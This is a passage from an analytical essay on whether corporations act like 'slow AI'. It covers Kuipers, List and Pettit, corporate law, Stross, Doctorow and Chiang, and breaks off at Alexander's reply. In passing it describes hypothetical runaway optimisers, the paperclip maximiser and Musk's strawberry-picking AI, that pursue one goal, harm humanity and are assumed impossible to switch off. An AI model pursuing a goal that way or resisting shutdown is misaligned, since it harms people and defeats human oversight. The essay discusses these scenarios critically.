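The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the people who outvoted him. Three flatmates can throw out a fourth without their household having a mind of its own. The same doubt applies to *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*. According to Mondaq, a Delaware court in April 2026 upheld a board's dismissal of a long-serving and highly successful chief executive, and rejected claims that the directors had acted in bad faith or under improper shareholder influence. Even if the directors were independent of the shareholders,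 they were still a handful of people making a decision.

Kuipers has a more general argument that seems better. Chief executives keep their jobs only while others see their actions as consistent with the company's goals, and the checks inside a company usually stop even a founder from changing its priorities very much. If so, the goals outlast the people, which is roughly what Case thinks about the zaibatsus in *Neuromancer*. But Kuipers gives no data for this, and there are large exceptions. According to Laster's (2024) Delaware ruling in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Mark Zuckerberg owns only 13.6% of the equity in Meta, which runs Facebook, but his shares carry most of the votes. It would therefore be hard for Meta to force him out the way Apple forced out Jobs.

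### A drive to survive

Kuipers also claims that companies have a survival drive. They can run out of money or be taken over by a rival, so the ones that accumulate and protect wealth tend to survive. Whether a robot has such a drive depends on its design.

The result resembles instrumental convergence, but in Kuipers's version nobody has to work out that survival is useful, because competition eliminates companies that neglect it.

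The analogy with natural selection is loose. Selection needs offspring that inherit their parents' traits, and companies seldom have offspring, although they do copy one another's methods. Many companies fail early. Directors also sometimes have a legal duty that conflicts with the company's survival. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the sale of a company becomes inevitable, the board's job is to get the highest price for the shareholders, and such a sale may well end the company's independence. Kuipers describes this ruling but not how badly it fits the idea that companies have a drive to survive.

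Kuipers adds that increasing shareholder value really means increasing the company's own assets and power. On this view, a company has to persuade its shareholders to leave their money in it, because mass selling would threaten its existence. But shareholders who sell normally get their money from the buyers, not from the company. Mass selling can still lower the share price and make a takeover easier.

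### No conscience and no imagination

Kuipers thinks it unlikely that companies are conscious in any meaningful sense. A company that can't feel pain, fear, shame or guilt can't regret what it has done, so it has no conscience. He also thinks companies lack imagination, the ability to picture something that doesn't exist yet. His example is again Jobs, who could envision a product and insist that the designers achieve it. When Apple removed him, it apparently lost a large part of its imagination.

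Kuipers also denies that companies are persons, and would replace the term "legal person" with "legal agent". Making a human being is slow and hard, and each stays separate from the others, so it is fairly clear who holds which rights. Companies, by contrast, are easy to create and can split, merge and own each other. In *Accelerando*, Manfred exploits this difference with his million companies.

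Kuipers is worried because companies now control much of the world's wealth and can use it to influence the laws meant to control them. He compares the human position to that of chickens and dairy cows, which face "subjugation" but not extinction. He doesn't think this future is inevitable. Companies already draw on their employees' imagination, and he suggests that they could also draw on their employees' consciences instead of overriding them with a simple goal such as profit above all.

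That remedy depends on having staff. Kuipers also imagines a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders, and so no human consciences to rely on. LoPucki later feared algorithmic entities for much the same reason.

### Three directors and a factory

Kuipers says that companies have their own goals and plans, but does little to show that these are more than the goals and plans of the people in them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue for this in *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument relies on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

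Suppose that a board of three has to decide whether to build a factory. The directors agree that they should build it if demand will grow and the costs will stay within budget, and otherwise not. They vote as follows:

| Director | Will demand grow? | Will costs stay within budget? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
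| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A board that followed the majority on every question would tell its bank that demand will grow, that the costs are under control, and that nothing else matters, but that it won't build.

The board can avoid this by voting only on the premises and accepting the conclusion that follows from them. It then builds the factory, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or it can vote only on the conclusion. It then doesn't build, but it has no agreed reason for the decision, which will cause trouble when a similar question comes up next year.

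The result is even stranger with a third premise, such as whether the planners will give permission. If each of the three directors doubts a different premise and accepts the other two, every premise passes by two votes to one. A board that votes on the premises then builds a factory that every director opposes.

Other rules besides majority voting have this problem too. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting four modest conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and settle each proposition by looking only at the members' views on it.

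The table is enough to prove this for three people. Under these conditions, only the number of supporters can matter, and the number needed must be the same for every proposition. Two directors accept each premise, and two accept that the premises are not both true. If two supporters are enough, the board accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the board has to reject "demand will grow" and accept its opposite, which has one supporter. One supporter is then enough for any proposition, so the board must also accept that both premises are true, because one director, Ana, believes this. That contradicts its rejection of "demand will grow".

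A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give something up, usually the practice of deciding each question by the members' opinions on that question alone. Its views still depend on what its members think, but nobody can work out the group's view on the factory just by asking the members about the factory.

This shows that a group's position can differ from that of every member, but it leaves open whether the group's position amounts to a belief. The three directors may also decide the result is unreasonable and talk until one of them changes their mind, as people on real boards do. The dilemma applies best to large organisations, where different departments settle the premises and nobody checks whether anyone agrees with the conclusion.

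### Groups as AI on social hardware

List applied the theory to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to pursue what it wants based on how it takes things to be. His example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

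A thermostat arguably passes this test too, but the test more directly requires beliefs and goals. A company could meet the belief condition without anyone in it holding the belief. For example, an insurer might set its prices for a particular street using tables that put the chance of a flood there at 2% a year, although none of its staff has ever thought about that street.

List concludes that group agents are a special case of AI, one that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. The idea depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Anyone who thinks a mind needs a brain will reject the argument for both companies and computers. Other philosophers have taken up the theme. The programme in the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) included a keynote by Kendy Hess on organisational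 structure as a form of AI technology.

List also points out that a group agent's actions depend on the people who are part of it, whereas people usually only design and start an AI system, which may then need little or nothing from them. AI systems could therefore become more independent of people than any company with human staff.

The practical question is whom to blame when a company causes harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed it. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) accepts that this can extend to criminal liability. Kuipers would presumably ask what it means to blame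 something that can't feel guilt, but a fine can still change what a company does.

### Only a way of speaking?

List argues that some organisations are agents because social scientists can't make sense of what they do without treating them that way. If a theory can't explain something without assuming that it has a certain property, that is a provisional reason to think it does. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds. This is List's reply to the common view that "Microsoft wants higher profits" is just shorthand for what its managers, directors and shareholders want. He also notes that economists already model the firm as a rational agent, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being does.

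The argument excludes crowds such as the pedestrians in a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. List also excludes strikers, because the individual workers are still the ones acting. The members of a group agent can fight over its aims, as long as treating the group as an agent still explains what it does overall.

The argument depends on whether explaining a corporation's behavior by what the corporation wants is indispensable or just convenient. For Apple in 1985 it seems merely convenient, because who disliked whom on the board would explain at least as much as what Apple wanted. Such an explanation is harder to do without for an oil company that has drilled for a century under a dozen chief executives. Nobody could predict the company's next decade from the personalities of its present staff, many of whom will have left by then. *The Intentional Synchronization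 of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an alternative based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, which starts from individuals who synchronize their intentions.

The sceptic's view is probably right about small firms and single dramatic decisions, and List's view about large firms over long periods. This is close to the spectrum Kuipers described, and it means that some companies are agents to a much greater degree than others.

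### Does the law make companies maximise profit?

Kuipers writes that people typically define a business corporation's basic goal as increasing shareholder value. If the law demanded this without exception, every company would begin with a goal that its own members could not change, a little like the paperclip maximiser. People who say the law does demand this usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919).

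Bainbridge (2023) sets out the facts of the case in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company earned almost $60 million on sales of $207 million. Henry Ford, who owned 59% of the shares, stopped the large special dividends the company had been paying because he wanted to spend the money on cheaper cars and an enormous new factory at River Rouge. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 5% each, sued. They also ran their own car business, which they had started with their Ford dividends.

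Ford testified that he wanted to do as much good as possible for everybody "and incidentally to make money", although he could have defended his plans as good for profits. Price cuts had helped to raise the company's market share from 9.7% in 1909 to 42.4% in 1917. After he roughly doubled wages to $5 a day in 1914, staff turnover fell from over 400% a year to 15% within about a year. Kuipers repeats the popular story that Ford paid several times the going rate so that his workers could afford his cars. Bainbridge says that Ford doubled wages, and emphasizes his wish to reduce absenteeism and turnover and to keep out unions.

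Roe (2021) thinks that *Dodge v. Ford* was largely about Ford's monopoly. An abstract of his article, in Harvard Law School's *Dodge v. Ford*, suggests that Ford kept quiet about the monopoly because telling a court he was protecting it would have hurt the brand with workers and customers.

The Michigan Supreme Court made the company pay a special dividend of about $19 million but let Ford build the factory. More than half of the dividend went to Ford as the largest shareholder. The judges also wrote that such a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous, because the court could have ordered the dividend without it.

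The business judgment rule usually protects directors from losing in court as Ford did. A court presumes that directors acted loyally, in good faith and on proper information. Unless a shareholder gives it reason to doubt this, the court won't judge whether the decision was a good one. Will (2026), a Delaware judge, defends the rule in the speech *Back to Basics*, arguing that directors would stop taking risks if they could be sued over every decision that turned out badly. The rule also lets a board raise wages or give to charity if it can plausibly say that the company will eventually benefit.

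*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows what happens when directors won't say so. Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, had three shareholders: Craig Newmark, James Buckmaster and the auction company eBay, which had bought 28.4%. After eBay started competing with craigslist, Newmark and Buckmaster acted to limit its power. They issued shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just under the 25% it needed to be sure of electing one of the three directors. They also adopted a poison pill, a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to build up a large holding, and said it would protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths.

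In his written opinion, on the Delaware Courts website, the judge expressed admiration for their wish to serve the public. But he held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, they had to promote its value for all the shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the share issue and the pill, which had to pass a stricter test than the business judgment rule because directors can use a pill to protect their own positions. He let them keep a change to the board elections that also stopped eBay from choosing a director by itself, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* notes. He added that under the business judgment rule he would not second-guess a rational belief that higher wages or a particular culture were good for shareholders.

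The law professor Lynn Stout rejected the whole tradition. *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008) summarises a debate in which she called *Dodge* bad law on this point and said that no modern jurisdiction follows it. She read the case as one about a controlling shareholder's duty not to mistreat the minority. Bainbridge answers that *Dodge* was good law in 1919 and still is. Miller (2023) goes further, saying that a lawyer who told Delaware directors they need not always manage for the shareholders' benefit would be committing malpractice.

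Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what directors ought to do from what a court will check, which Laster calls the standard of conduct and the standard of review. M. Todd Henderson, the historian of the case, made a similar distinction, which Legal History Blog's *Henderson Everything Old is New Again* (2007) reproduces. He wrote that maximising shareholder wealth is a standard of conduct, not a legal mandate, and that the business judgment rule protects many departures from it. Delaware law has clearly gone against Stout on the standard of conduct. Will says that the interests of employees, customers and the environment can be "a means, but not an end". But Stout was mostly right about how little the courts enforce this standard.

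Laster's own ruling shows how narrow the duty is. A Meta shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose if Meta makes money by damaging the rest of the economy. Laster dismissed the case because Meta's directors owe their duty to shareholders only as owners of Meta. He recognised the problem, giving the example of a factory whose owners keep the savings from a dirtier process while the neighbours suffer most of the harm. This is good evidence for the fourth step of the argument about corporations, that their goals can differ from human interests. Even Meta's owners don't quite share its goal, since large diversified institutions hold three-quarters of its publicly traded shares.

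Founders can choose a different goal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) reports Laster's view that a company's charter can redirect its directors' duties, for instance by limiting the company to a particular purpose. Since 2013 Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

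A Delaware court ruled on a company of that form in July 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). MPower, which lends to international students, was running out of cash, and its board accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued. The court held that the *Revlon* duty to put the highest price first does not apply to such companies, and dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors were conflicted, uninformed or wildly unreasonable. An appeal could still change this. Will's speech gives the argument against extending such freedom to every company: a board that can justify any decision by pointing to somebody's interests "becomes accountable to no one".

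The law does not require companies to make as much profit as possible. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must treat shareholder value as the final goal, but they have wide freedom over how and when to pursue it. British law similarly requires directors to promote the company's success for its members' benefit while considering employees, the community and the environment. Kuipers reached nearly the same conclusion in 2012, pointing out that a company with farmland or coastal property could easily justify spending on climate change. Companies that ignore such concerns mostly do so by choice, not because the law requires it.

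### Good enough decisions

Even a board that wanted the highest possible profit would have to find out which decisions produce it. The American social scientist Herbert Simon thought that organisations can't do this and don't really try. As a student in the 1930s, he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. One public body maintained the grounds and another supervised the children, and they disagreed about how to divide the money. According to economic theory, they should have compared the benefit of spending an extra dollar on maintenance with that of spending it on supervision. Nobody did this or knew how to, and the officials argued instead from the goals of their own departments.

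Simon developed this into a theory of decisions in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later papers. People have limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, so they "satisfice", a word he introduced in 1956 for choosing an option that is good enough. Somebody selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. The seller raises the figure if offers come easily and lowers it if none come. To find the best offer, the seller would have to compare every offer that anyone might make.

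A company can satisfice too, by setting a target for profit or market share and looking for something better only when it misses the target. This makes it less alarming than the paperclip maximiser, which always seeks more paperclips. But it can still use harmful means to hit a modest target, and strong competition may keep pushing the target up. A satisficer is still an agent, so Kuipers's argument holds even if companies don't maximise anything.

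Simon's work on organisations led him to AI. In the early 1950s he was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where Allen Newell was studying how the crew of an air-defence centre handled information as a group. Newell's team used a computer to print imitation radar maps for the crew, which helped convince both men that computers could work with symbols as well as numbers. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they designed the Logic Theorist, often described as the first AI program. It searched for proofs in logic, using rules of thumb to pick promising steps because trying every possible step would have taken too long. It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

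In January 1956, before the computer version of the program was ready, Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students to run it by hand. He gave each of them a card with the instructions for one part. By following the cards, the group proved theorems, although no one in it needed to understand the proofs.

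## Stross's account of corporations as old, slow AI

Stross came to the comparison with AI through politics, and at first he compared companies with aliens. His December 2010 blog post "Invaders from Mars" tries to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing. *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010) summarises his answer, which is that companies first gained legal personhood and then captured democratic politics through bribery and subtler kinds of corruption.

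### The alien invasion of 2010

In the post, Stross describes companies as "hive organisms". Workers join and leave, but while they belong to the hive they put its goals ahead of their own. The hive seeks growth and profit and avoids pain, which for a company means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in shareholder value. In an extract on the blog ayjay, Stross adds that companies live for about 30 years on average but are "potentially immortal", care little about the distant future and generally lack empathy. They can wear down their critics with lawsuits, and chief executives and politicians who cooperate with them live very comfortably. Stross concludes that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion."

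In *Open Letter to Charlie Stross*, Boudreaux (2010) replied that the description fits governments better, since he can refuse to deal with a company but has to obey the state. But Stross was complaining about companies' influence on the law, which nobody can avoid by refusing to deal with them. Boudreaux's reply would be a good answer to a complaint about companies as sellers.

The economist Paul Krugman made a more damaging objection, which Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) reprints. In the financial crisis, Krugman saw greedy individuals using companies such as Lehman Brothers and AIG to enrich themselves, "often bringing the corporations down in the process". If these companies were organisms that avoid pain and whose members put the hive first, they should have stopped those people.

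Frase liked the post but thought its real subject was capitalism. In Marx's account, capitalists have to keep turning money into more money, and come to see this need as their own. Frase added that because people made these aliens, a robot takeover would be a better comparison than an invasion, and seven years later Stross was comparing companies with machines.

### The steps of the 2017 talk

Stross's *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017) is the text of a speech to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference held that year in Leipzig. Boing Boing (2017) grouped it with similar arguments by Ted Chiang and Cory Doctorow.

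Stross told the audience that people developed AI between 1553 and 1844. The later date is the year of the *Joint Stock Companies Act*, which let companies register for a fee. He didn't explain the earlier date, but he probably meant the year English merchants set up what became the Muscovy Company, an early company with shareholders.

Stross starts by claiming that companies are artificial, that the law treats them as people, and that they have goals and act on them. The first two claims are easy to accept. He asserts the third without arguing for it, but Kuipers and List both give reasons for it.

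He then argues that no particular person matters much to a company. It keeps employees only while they do their jobs, and it can replace them as a body replaces cells. Sometimes it can use a machine instead, which he compares to a prosthesis. A company can even remove its boss. Stross's example is Harvey Weinstein, the film producer, whose company had fired him two months earlier after many women accused him of sexual harassment and assault. Kuipers used Steve Jobs to make the same point, and Jobs is the better example, because Apple carried on without him, while Weinstein's company filed for bankruptcy within six months of firing him.

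Stross then compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, a machine Elon Musk fears. He thinks Musk has overlooked the maximisers he already runs. Tesla maximises batteries, SpaceX maximises the payload it puts into orbit, and SolarCity maximises solar panels. All of them also need revenue, as do brewers and life insurers, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Stross calls this shared need instrumental convergence and says money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals.

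The term fits, since companies with very different aims need the same means. But Stross also calls revenue a "paperclip-maximizer goal" that all companies share, which doesn't follow from their needing it. Mammals have to breathe, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible. A company that needs money will seek ever more of it only if something else pushes it to, such as demanding shareholders or strong competition. Revenue is also an odd thing to maximise, because a shop can increase it by selling goods at a loss, as Claudius did with tungsten cubes.

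Stross later qualifies the comparison. He says real companies have "multiple agendas": their stated goal, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. This is a large concession. The paperclip maximiser is frightening because it has nothing to weigh against paperclips, whereas a company with several goals can give up some of one for another. By including the wishes of whoever is in charge, Stross also makes room again for Krugman's greedy individuals.

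### Cars as a paperclip maximiser

The talk's main example is the car industry. Mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, which need oil from land that somebody else owns. Stross blames this need for the occupation of Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. Cars also lead to laws against jaywalking and planning rules that spread towns out to suit drivers. Buses and trams work best in dense cities, so each new suburb makes them less useful.

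Companies pay lobbyists to get the laws they want, and sometimes bribe politicians. Stross's example is Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines in the 1960s while road building surged. Marples made a fortune from shares in a company that built motorways. But this looks more like a man using his office to get rich than a company pursuing its own goals.

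Stross admits that the car industry by itself "isn't a pure paperclip maximizer". He sees the outline of one only when he adds the oil companies, road builders, accident insurers and others. He says that together they kill about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of the drive to sell new cars, and he takes that figure from the World Health Organization. He says the toll rivals that of the First World War. That war killed roughly nine million soldiers in just over four years. At the rate Stross gives, road accidents would take about seven years to kill as many people.

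The number of deaths is appalling, but the example is much weaker evidence of a single optimiser than of many companies, each pursuing its own business, producing a result that none of them chose. The businesses on Stross's list have different interests. An insurer has to pay out after a crash, so it has a reason to want safer cars even if they cost more to make. Stross also says little about the people who buy cars because they find them useful, although their choices shaped towns as well.

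### Capture and lag

Stross credits regulation with making cars much safer. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars still had no crumple zones in the 1970s. He sees regulators as the main defence against companies that behave like paperclip maximisers, and describes two ways regulators fail.

One is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Ajit Pai, then head of the US Federal Communications Commission, had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. In December 2017 he voted to abolish net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. This doesn't prove capture, because Pai might have opposed the rules anyway. Stross's general explanation is more convincing. A regulator of complicated technology has to hire people who understand it,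 and most of them come from the industry. They may then help their former colleagues by keeping out new competitors or removing protections for the public.

Stross also describes regulatory lag, when technology changes faster than the rules. An EU directive made websites warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them. Stross thinks this would have been useful in 1993 or 1996, but it took effect in 2011, when websites had other ways to track people. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that it went through five years of change every year. By that measure, the rule was 75 to 90 years late. Stross's other example is Uber, which the European Court of Justice classed as a taxi service eight years after it was founded. By then it had spread around the world, subsidising its drivers to put competitors out of business.

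The law's slowness to respond matters most to Stross's argument about AI. Companies change slowly enough for legislators to catch up eventually, as they did with seat belts, but he expects the law to cope even worse with software that changes faster. He also expects corporations, the slow AIs, to build the fast ones. He calls advertising the product of a slow AI and thinks funding the web with it, from 1995, was a terrible mistake. Each person has only 168 hours of attention a week, so advertisers need to know what will hold it, and anger works as well as pleasure.

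The talk ends with an imagined phone app that trains its users to work in teams and then rewards them for attacking a minority. The developer is only trying to make money and doesn't hate anyone. One reader objected that such a developer would surely be a Nazi. Another answered that arms manufacturers and prison owners already profit from violence. Stross offers no remedy and describes the talk as a polemic meant to start a discussion.

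### How long companies live

Stross says in the talk that a typical company on the S&P 500 lasted 60 years in the 1950s but now lasts less than 20. The S&P 500 is a list of about 500 large American companies with publicly traded shares. Figures like his usually measure how long companies stay on the list. The average stay is about 60 years if eight of the 500 leave each year, and 20 years if 25 leave. The 60-year figure must come from this kind of calculation, because the list has had 500 companies only since 1957.

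A company can leave the list without going out of business. It drops off if another company buys it, if it goes private, or if it shrinks while others grow. The computer maker Dell left in 2013, when its founder took it private, and returned in 2024.

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) used better data, covering more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing is roughly the same at any age. About half of the companies disappear in any ten years, which means a risk of nearly 7% a year and an average life of about 14 years. At that rate, one company in 64 would last 60 years and about one in a thousand would last a century. In *This is how long your business will last, according to science*, Iyengar (2015) notes that these disappearances include mergers and takeovers as well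 as bankruptcies.

This contradicts Stross's claim in the talk that companies have "a natural life cycle". People become more likely to die as they get old, but a company that has traded for fifty years is apparently as likely to survive the next ten as one that has traded for five. His 2010 description was more accurate, since a company that doesn't age could in principle live forever, though few are lucky enough to last long.

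The decline he mentions seems real, although the 60 years is a poor measure of it. *Die Another Day* (2015), from the consulting firm BCG, found that the average age at which American public companies disappear had nearly halved in three decades. Almost one in ten now disappears each year, four times the rate in 1965, according to The Fiscal Times' *U.S. Companies Are Dying Faster Than Ever* (2015). BCG attributes the change to a wave of smaller, younger companies that joined the stock market between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. If so, the figures partly reflect a change in the kinds of companies that sell shares to the public.

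Such short lives make the immortal optimiser much less plausible. Even if every company needs to survive, most are bad at it, and a typical public company disappears well before a new employee would retire. Something usually stops it, often a larger company, whereas the paperclip maximiser has no rival strong enough to stop it.

A company can still do a lot of harm in 14 years, and it has little reason to worry about damage that will appear in 50. Takeovers also leave much of a company intact. The buyer gets its factories, patents and many of its staff, and may keep it as a subsidiary with its own legal personality. Stross calls companies cannibals for this reason. But if companies come and go while the pursuit of profit continues, the market is what lasts, as Frase argued in 2010. Stross's car example relies on the same shift from single companies to a whole economy. An economy has no board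 and no agreed goal, so it is much harder to describe as an agent than a company is.

### Boeing's missing mind

Stross returned to the subject in December 2019 at a University of Edinburgh conference on information technology. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes his main example, the Boeing 787. The airliner has about six million parts, and no engineer could design it alone, but Boeing and its suppliers have a process for designing, building and maintaining it that doesn't depend on any one person.

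He calls this Boeing's "Chinese Room", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Simon's family, with their cards, were in much the same position as the person in the room.

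Stross says, "I don't think Boeing has a mind as such". He thinks the company works as a makeshift, rule-following AI system with drives like those of a living thing. It takes in materials and money, turns them into products and uses the surplus to buy more materials. He adds that companies become more efficient when they replace fallible people with machines.

This version is easier to defend than the 2010 post because it doesn't require a company to feel or understand anything. But the Chinese Room differs from Boeing in one respect, because the person in the room understands none of the conversation, while Boeing's engineers understand their own parts of the aircraft very well. The company depends on their understanding as well as on its rules, which is one reason they are harder to replace than cells in a body.

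### The singularity and what has happened since

Stross doesn't believe in the singularity, though readers of *Accelerando* sometimes assume he does. He tried to correct them in an essay before the 2017 talk, writing that "Santa Claus doesn't exist", a line quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. In the talk, he calls transhumanism, the hope of using technology to outgrow human limits, "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He compares the singularity to a story in which a miracle happens whenever the plot needs one.

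In 2017 he also saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive "any time now", and said that hardly anyone wanted it except "some freaks in university cognitive science departments". He was wrong about both self-direction and demand. AI agents now do long tasks by themselves, including much of the programming at software companies, and some of the world's richest firms are competing to build AI that can do everything people can. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to *August 2026 AI links* (2026).

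Stross also predicted that AI would be no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. He may well be right, but this is not very reassuring, because an AI unlike human intelligence could still outperform it, just as a 737 flies much faster than a seagull. The resemblance to Christianity also doesn't show that a belief is false, since a true belief can have religious roots.

Stross has not changed his mind. AFP's *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross' dark take on Silicon Valley 'religion'*, an interview twenty years after *Accelerando*, reports that he is writing about far-future believers who fight holy wars over an AI heaven that nobody has built. In a comment on *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, he called current AI a "hype bubble" and was fairly certain it would burst within months, but it had not burst by December 2026.

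In a post listed in August 2026, Stross described language models as "word-association mechanisms" and saw no reason to think them sentient. He explained that people evolved to look for intentions behind events, so they imagine a mind behind any text they read. The same habit could explain why people see a mind behind a company. Stross avoids this problem by denying that Boeing has a mind, but he was still willing to call it an AI system. If a company can count as AI without being sentient, a language model that pursues goals and uses tools has at least as good a claim to be called AI.

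Stross's recent writing about companies is also hard to reconcile with his comparison of them to hives. In the blog post *Barnum's Law of CEOs* (2025), he asks why executives make their staff use AI even when it slows them down. He cites a study in which programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, although the tools it tested are now well out of date. He argues that chief executives spend much of the day judging arguments between departments, so they are too easily impressed by language models, which are very good at producing plausible arguments. He adds that all companies are "Stalinist command economies" on the inside. His 2017 account treated the boss as another replaceable part, but in this one a chief executive's weakness for a good argument can make a whole company less productive.

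## Chiang's charge that fear of AI is projection, and Alexander's reply

In his talk, Stross made fun of Elon Musk for fearing a paperclip maximiser while running several companies that Stross thought fit the description. Two other science-fiction writers, Cory Doctorow and Ted Chiang, went further and argued that companies are the reason people fear AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang at length. Their exchange is mainly about what the comparison between companies and AI can prove.

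### People as gut flora

In *Skynet Ascendant*, a July 2015 column for Locus magazine, Doctorow argued that science fiction predicts the future badly but shows what its readers were worried about. Writers imagine all sorts of futures, and the public buys the ones that match its hopes and fears. After the Second World War, when governments built motorways and the middle class grew richer, popular stories featured cities in space. In the 1980s, as wealth became more concentrated, novels such as *Neuromancer* put the very rich in orbit and skilled workers in a disposable underclass. By 2015 the favourite impossibility was runaway AI, such as Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in *The Terminator* (1984).

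Doctorow thought the AI of the time was too feeble to explain this fear. Google's self-driving cars could use only roads that people had mapped by hand, and personalised advertising hardly worked. He looked for something else that people might be afraid of, and decided "it's corporations". He describes them as running on a kind of code, of financial regulation and accounting practices, with people as their "inconvenient gut-flora". A body depends on its gut bacteria but can replace any of them, and it fights off those that attack it. Doctorow thinks companies treat people the same way, without emotion.

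The image conveys indifference well, but workers, unlike bacteria, can resign. One reader commented that attracting talented workers is much harder than eating yogurt to replenish gut bacteria. Doctorow also claims that the law "literally prohibits" companies from treating people with empathy, but the business judgment rule contradicts this.

Doctorow's reading of the stories is hard to test. Another reader thought zombies mattered more to the public than AI, and took them to stand for the rebellious masses. Skynet kills most of humanity by starting a nuclear war, so The Terminator may reflect the Cold War more than big business. Doctorow did sensibly give technical reasons for thinking the fear exaggerated before he looked for a psychological explanation. But those reasons are much less convincing now that Google's self-driving car project has become Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

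### Musk's strawberry picker

Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, attributed the fear of AI to the outlook of the people who run technology companies. Chiang (2017) opened *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, with an example Musk had given to Vanity Fair. In the example, an AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to do the job better. It eventually turns the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields, and humanity dies out as a side effect.

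Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but that some technologists believe it because they are used to organisations that behave this way. Every start-up, he argued, wants to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and end up with a monopoly. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. The people who warn about the imagined AI also assume that nobody could switch it off. Chiang compared this assumption to the belief, common in the technology industry since the 1990s, that governments have no authority over the internet.

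Chiang's main argument concerns what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition or patterns in one's own behaviour. He had found it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could, yet never stop to consider whether what it was doing was a good idea. Then he realised that companies don't do this either. The people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but he thought capitalism weakens it by making them replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

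Chiang concluded that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He doubted the more cynical explanation, that technology companies warn about AI to distract people from their own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been issuing the loudest warnings, and he was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang accepted that the fears were probably sincere, but added that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He found it ironic that people talked about making AI friendly when they had done nothing to align Facebook's goals with the public good. He wanted companies to reconsider their priorities, as a person might after a wake-up call, but he didn't want to abolish capitalism.

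The argument about insight counts against Chiang's conclusion. If a company full of thoughtful people can go on doing harm because nothing rewards them for stopping, then intelligence is not enough to make a system question its goal. The strawberry-picking AI could understand that people want to live and still have no reason to act on it.

### Alexander's reply

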